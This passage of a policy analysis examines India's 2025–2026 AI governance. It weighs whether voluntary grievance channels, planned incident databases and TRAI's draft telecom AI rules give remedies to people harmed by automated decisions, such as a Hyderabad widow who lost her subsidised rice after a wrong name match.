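In January 2026 the Principal Scientific Adviser's office again proposed the database in a white paper. Reports would come from public bodies, private entities, researchers and civil society organisations, according to ANI's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). The list omits individuals, whom the Committee had included. If the government followed it, the widow would need a charity or researcher to report for her.

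ANI also reports that the database would draw on international examples such as the OECD's incident monitor. That monitor collects cases from news articles, so it would probably miss a single stopped pension in a village. The white paper did not commit the government to building anything. An official statement in IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* describes the paper's series as explanatory documents meant to inform deliberation.

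Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes plans for individual sectors that were also at an early stage. India was then developing guidelines for reporting AI failures in telecoms, power and energy, along with a central database.

The existing incident reporting systems were for security. Besides CERT-In's system, the securities regulator SEBI launched an incident reporting portal in August 2026 (Sen, 2026, *SEBI launches two portals to bolster cybersecurity, incident reporting across securities market*). SEBI's portal is for cyber incidents, so an investor who received bad advice from an AI tool would have to complain elsewhere.

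The government has at least created a body that could act on incident data. On 13 April 2026, MeitY announced the AI Governance and Economic Group, which Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* describes as the central body for developing and coordinating AI policy. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* lists mostly ministers, advisers and senior officials as members. The list does not include the RBI or any other sectoral regulator, although the Committee had suggested including regulators in such a group and expected regulators to run local databases.

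The government's overdue consultation paper on AI regulation was to cover harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). It could also have clarified the plans for incident reporting. Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

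## Whether the remedies are enough

On 19 December 2025, Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, told the Rajya Sabha that the guidelines introduce no new statutory mechanisms "such as independent audits, appeals, or new oversight bodies". The guidelines instead rely on existing laws, and sectoral regulators keep their enforcement role, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment* (2025).

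In the Review of Democracy op-ed *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that the remedies are not enough, especially when the state uses AI. Consumer groups have objected to telecom companies deciding appeals against themselves, though their objections were not specifically about AI. The objections about voluntary channels, undisclosed AI and compensation are based mainly on the wording of the guidelines.

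### The case for relying on existing law

Existing laws mostly apply to what an organisation does, whatever technology it uses. A bank that sends a borrower a misleading letter breaks the same rules whether a clerk or an AI model wrote it. This can help the borrower, who does not have to prove that AI was involved. A special tribunal for AI complaints might have to decide that before it could hear the case.

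New rules also cost small firms more, relative to their size, than large ones. The Committee therefore advises regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements" such as licences unless they are necessary (p. 43). India has tried a similar requirement before. In March 2024 MeitY told AI companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after an industry backlash, as Pattanaik recounts.

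The Committee expects voluntary measures to produce evidence for later binding rules (p. 27). Regulators could see which complaint channels work before deciding what to require of everyone.

The argument about cost is much weaker for a complaints desk than for a licence. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* treat grievance mechanisms as a "basic" commitment, suitable even for low-risk uses. The argument from existing law also has a gap, because Prasada's statement relied on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and most of the duties in that Act do not take effect until May 2027. The statement also says the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment" of high-risk systems, but the guidelines have no legal force, so any restriction has to come from another law.

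### Channels without a legal duty

Because the guidelines carry no penalty, the firms that most need a complaints channel have the least reason to set one up. A channel costs money and creates a written record of what went wrong. A firm that tests its software carefully can expect few complaints and has little to fear from inviting them, but one that bought a cheap hiring tool and never checked it can expect many, and it avoids both the expense and the record by having no channel.

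The Committee hopes that firms will feel "meaningful pressure to comply" in other ways (p. 31). Competitors and civil society groups could expose bad practice, and parliamentary committees could question companies. Firms that adopt safeguards might gain government endorsement, access to regulatory sandboxes or investment. Such pressure could work on a company that sells AI to banks, because a bank can ask the company how it handles complaints before buying from it. An employer is under less pressure because the applicants it rejects are not its customers and rarely meet one another.

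A legal duty would not be enough either. Telecom operators already have to handle complaints, yet half of the consumers who had complained to their operator in the previous three years said the complaint went unresolved, according to LocalCircles' *1 in 2 telecom consumers who registered a grievance*. Dissatisfied people may be more likely to answer such a survey, and some of their complaints may have been unfounded. Even so, channels that companies can close at will are unlikely to do better.

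MeitY "may publish" a compliance schedule (p. 31), and the suggested period for doing so ended on 5 November 2026. Such a schedule would not resolve the objection either, because it need not cover complaints channels. An employer could publish a transparency report and certify its own hiring tool without giving applicants a way to complain.

### Deployers judging themselves

Even with a good internal channel, the deployer judges its own decision. The reviewer works for the deployer, and accepting one complaint may mean admitting that hundreds of similar decisions were wrong. If neither the GAC nor an ombudsman can hear the case, the complainant may have to go to court.

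In 2026, India's telecoms industry had a dispute over how appeals against operators' handling of complaints are reviewed. An advisory committee with representatives of operators and consumers reviews them. TRAI, the telecom regulator, proposed to abolish the committee and leave the decisions to the operators' senior officials, according to bharatnet.in's *Consumer Bodies Oppose TRAI Move to Scrap Complaint Appeals Advisory Committee*. In its release of 7 May, which TelecomTalk quotes, TRAI said the appeal rules needed to become more accessible, clear and efficient.

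Consumer groups replied that removing the advisory committee would create institutional bias, because appeals would no longer include an independent view. One group also alleged that operators often fail to put complaints before the committee on time. *Consumer groups oppose TRAI proposal to remove advisory committee for complaint appeals* reports that the groups want to keep the committee, let it meet online and give it five to seven days to make a recommendation. On that timetable, getting an independent view need not cause a long delay.

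TRAI also proposed cutting the time to file an appeal from 30 days to 15. The consumer organisation CUTS (2026) objected that the effects of some problems, such as recurring deductions or a deactivation over identity checks, may not be apparent right away. The same is true of many AI errors. A borrower might discover only months later that a lender's model had used someone else's repayment record.

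It makes sense to start with the deployer, which has the records and can correct an obvious mistake in a day. A single appeals body for all AI would need to understand lending, medicine and recruitment, and it would overlap with existing bodies. But neither reason justifies letting an employer or hospital decide an appeal without anyone from outside. The telecoms committee is a modest example of how to include an outsider, although it only helps if operators send it the cases.

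### Decisions people do not know about

People who don't know what caused a result can still complain about it, but they may complain about the wrong thing. Suppose a telecom operator's fraud filter blocks a delivery driver's number because the driver makes many short calls. The driver may assume there is a billing problem and send proof of payment. An employee could confirm that the bill is paid and close the complaint without checking the filter.

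The deployer knows that it used AI, so it could easily tell the driver. On page 32, the Committee does not ask it to do so. The Committee comes closer on page 29, where it suggests that technical measures could make automated decisions more transparent when they affect "life or livelihood", but it does not propose a right to be told that AI was used.

In a LocalCircles survey of telecom users, 88% wanted their provider to tell them when AI affected their service, according to the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026). When an AI-based decision caused harm, 74% wanted a human to review every case and consumers to have a right of appeal. Another 18% wanted human involvement at least in major decisions, such as stopping a service, closing an account or rejecting a complaint.

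The survey drew more than 88,000 responses from 322 districts, but people who answer polls on a community platform are not a random sample of India, and 63% of the respondents were men. People who want to know about AI also may not read notices about it. If an operator sent a message every time software filtered a spam call, most customers would soon ignore the messages. A duty to notify people only about the major decisions in the survey would cost companies less and be more useful to the driver.

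### Complaints about the state's own AI

Pattanaik's main example is a widow in Hyderabad, whose case Al Jazeera reported in 2024. Samagra Vedika, a platform run by the state of Telangana, wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner with a similar name. Officials accepted the match, and the family lost its subsidised rice. Thousands of other families also lost support and had to prove that they were poor. Pattanaik stresses that nobody explained the decision and that no law required an official to review it.

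A grievance channel run by the same department might not have helped her. Her complaint would have gone to the officials who had trusted the software, and the department would have had to admit that its checks were failing. The central government's complaints portal has a similar weakness because it sends complaints back to the department concerned.

The state is in one respect easier to challenge than a company, because the High Courts can issue writs against it. A single ruling could help thousands of families. But a household that has lost its rice ration needs an answer within days, and a petition to a High Court normally requires a lawyer.

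Pattanaik also objects more broadly that almost all of India's AI rules target platforms and private companies, and that they rest on executive rules, which one ministry can issue or reverse without a vote in Parliament. Non-binding guidelines cannot create rights. Pattanaik therefore wants an AI law that holds the state to the same standard as business.

This argument is stronger on enforcement than on the wording of page 32. "Organisations deploying AI systems" can include a welfare department, so the Committee has not clearly exempted the state. The widow lacked a reviewer outside the department and a rule requiring officials to check the match before they stopped her rice.

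The state's use of AI is likely to grow. Aryan (2026) reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* that in October 2026 the government planned to select companies that could bid for AI projects in central and state departments. The government could use the contracts for these projects to require suppliers to keep records of each decision and help investigate complaints, which would not need a new law.

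### Compensation and first-time errors

A promise to retrain a model does not compensate a patient who received the wrong treatment. Page 32 contains no promise of compensation and refers to the RBI committee's call for tolerance of first-time errors, so the first people harmed by a new system could go uncompensated while the deployer learns from its mistakes.

If a regulator tolerates a bank's first mistake, customers can still bring their own claims. Tolerance may also protect later customers, because a bank that expects a fine has a reason to hide its mistake, and other banks may then repeat it.

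It is unclear what counts as a first-time error. If ten banks buy the same credit model and it fails in the same way at each, every bank could describe the failure as its first. The RBI would need shared records of failures to see that the same one had happened at other banks, and India does not yet have a database for them.

A claimant also has to work out who should pay. The Committee included "clear liability regimes" among its short-term tasks (p. 38), which suggests it did not find the present law clear enough. The Data Security Council of India published a liability guide for AI agents on 30 October 2026. The guide sets out where responsibility lies among the companies that supply and use these systems but proposes no new standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide for Agentic AI* (2026).

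The guide supports the government's view that existing law can deal with AI, but as an industry document it does not bind courts. It could help patients indirectly if a hospital and its software supplier used it to agree in advance who pays for which kind of failure, because they would then have less reason to send a patient back and forth between them.

### TRAI's draft guidelines

The best evidence for the government's approach came the same day, when TRAI published draft guidelines on AI in telecoms. TRAI wanted to ensure "consistent and responsible implementation" of the national guidelines in its sector, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). The Committee hoped regulators would turn general advice into specific duties in this way.

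EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) describes the main rules proposed for telecom operators. Each operator would need a board-approved AI policy and a safety committee led by a senior executive. A designated officer would have to approve every AI system before use. Operators would record and investigate all AI incidents and report the critical and high-severity ones to TRAI.

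The draft calls for a central database of AI incidents and a separate one for reports of AI-related harm to telecom users. The second, which has no equivalent in the national guidelines, would also record how each case was resolved. TRAI could use it to see, for example, whether one operator had restored most wrongly blocked numbers while another had restored hardly any.

Operators would also be accountable for the results of AI systems they bought from others, so the delivery driver with a blocked number could hold the operator to account without finding out who made the filter. However, making the operator answer to a regulator would not in itself compensate the driver, who might still have to claim separately for lost work.

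How well the draft protects people will depend partly on how operators classify their systems. Operators would rate each system as high, medium or low risk, based on its importance to the network and its possible effect on consumers. In *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, Kumar (2026) says a system that manages network traffic could be high-risk, while a chatbot for routine queries could be lower. A low rating is sensible for a chatbot that explains tariffs, but it would be wrong if the chatbot can also reject complaints, because a mistake could cut a customer off from help.

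TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said in September that consumers' trust depends partly on "effective redressal when something goes wrong", and he warned about systems that wrongly identify legitimate customers as harmful, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). A wrongly blocked customer would need a quick and fair appeal. If TRAI adopts both of its 2026 proposals as drafted, it will know more about harm from AI, but the operator's own officials will still decide appeals.

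TRAI's draft AI guidelines were not yet in effect in early December. Comments had closed on 27 November, and TRAI had set no date for a final decision. The draft also left open the deadlines for reporting incidents, as Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* noted. Even the final guidelines would cover only telecoms. Recruitment has no sectoral regulator that could issue similar guidelines to protect applicants rejected by hiring tools.

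### The move towards an AI law

Defenders of the government's flexible approach can say it worked, because ministers changed their minds about legislation within a year, when they thought the risks had grown. Critics can reply that people harmed in the meantime had no new remedy, and that a law will take even longer.

It is also unclear whether evidence of harm to individuals led to the change. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in October that AI's risks now warranted a law but did not explain what had prompted the change, EconoTimes reported. The Committee had wanted incident reports to guide policy, but there was no national database to supply them.

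The plans described so far focus on AI companies. Aryan reported that the unified framework officials discussed in April would cover language model and chatbot developers that operate or offer services in India. One official said these companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws".

Vaishnaw's consultation paper was to cover safety, a "human-first approach", skills, inclusion and limiting harm. He also said that a law alone could not regulate AI. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* adds deepfakes and psychological risks, and reports that he wanted technology companies to take much of the responsibility for preventing harm. Several of these themes could include a right to complain or appeal, but none guarantees one.

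The overdue paper cannot help complainants until it is published. Hindustan Times reported that the delay came amid global concern about AI and encryption. These concerns are serious, but they could draw attention away from refused loans and stopped pensions.

Much will depend on whom the law covers. Rules for chatbot companies could give a clearer claim to users who received harmful advice. They would do less for the rejected job applicant, because an employer that uses a hiring tool is not an AI company. They would not help someone like the widow in Hyderabad unless they also applied to the state.
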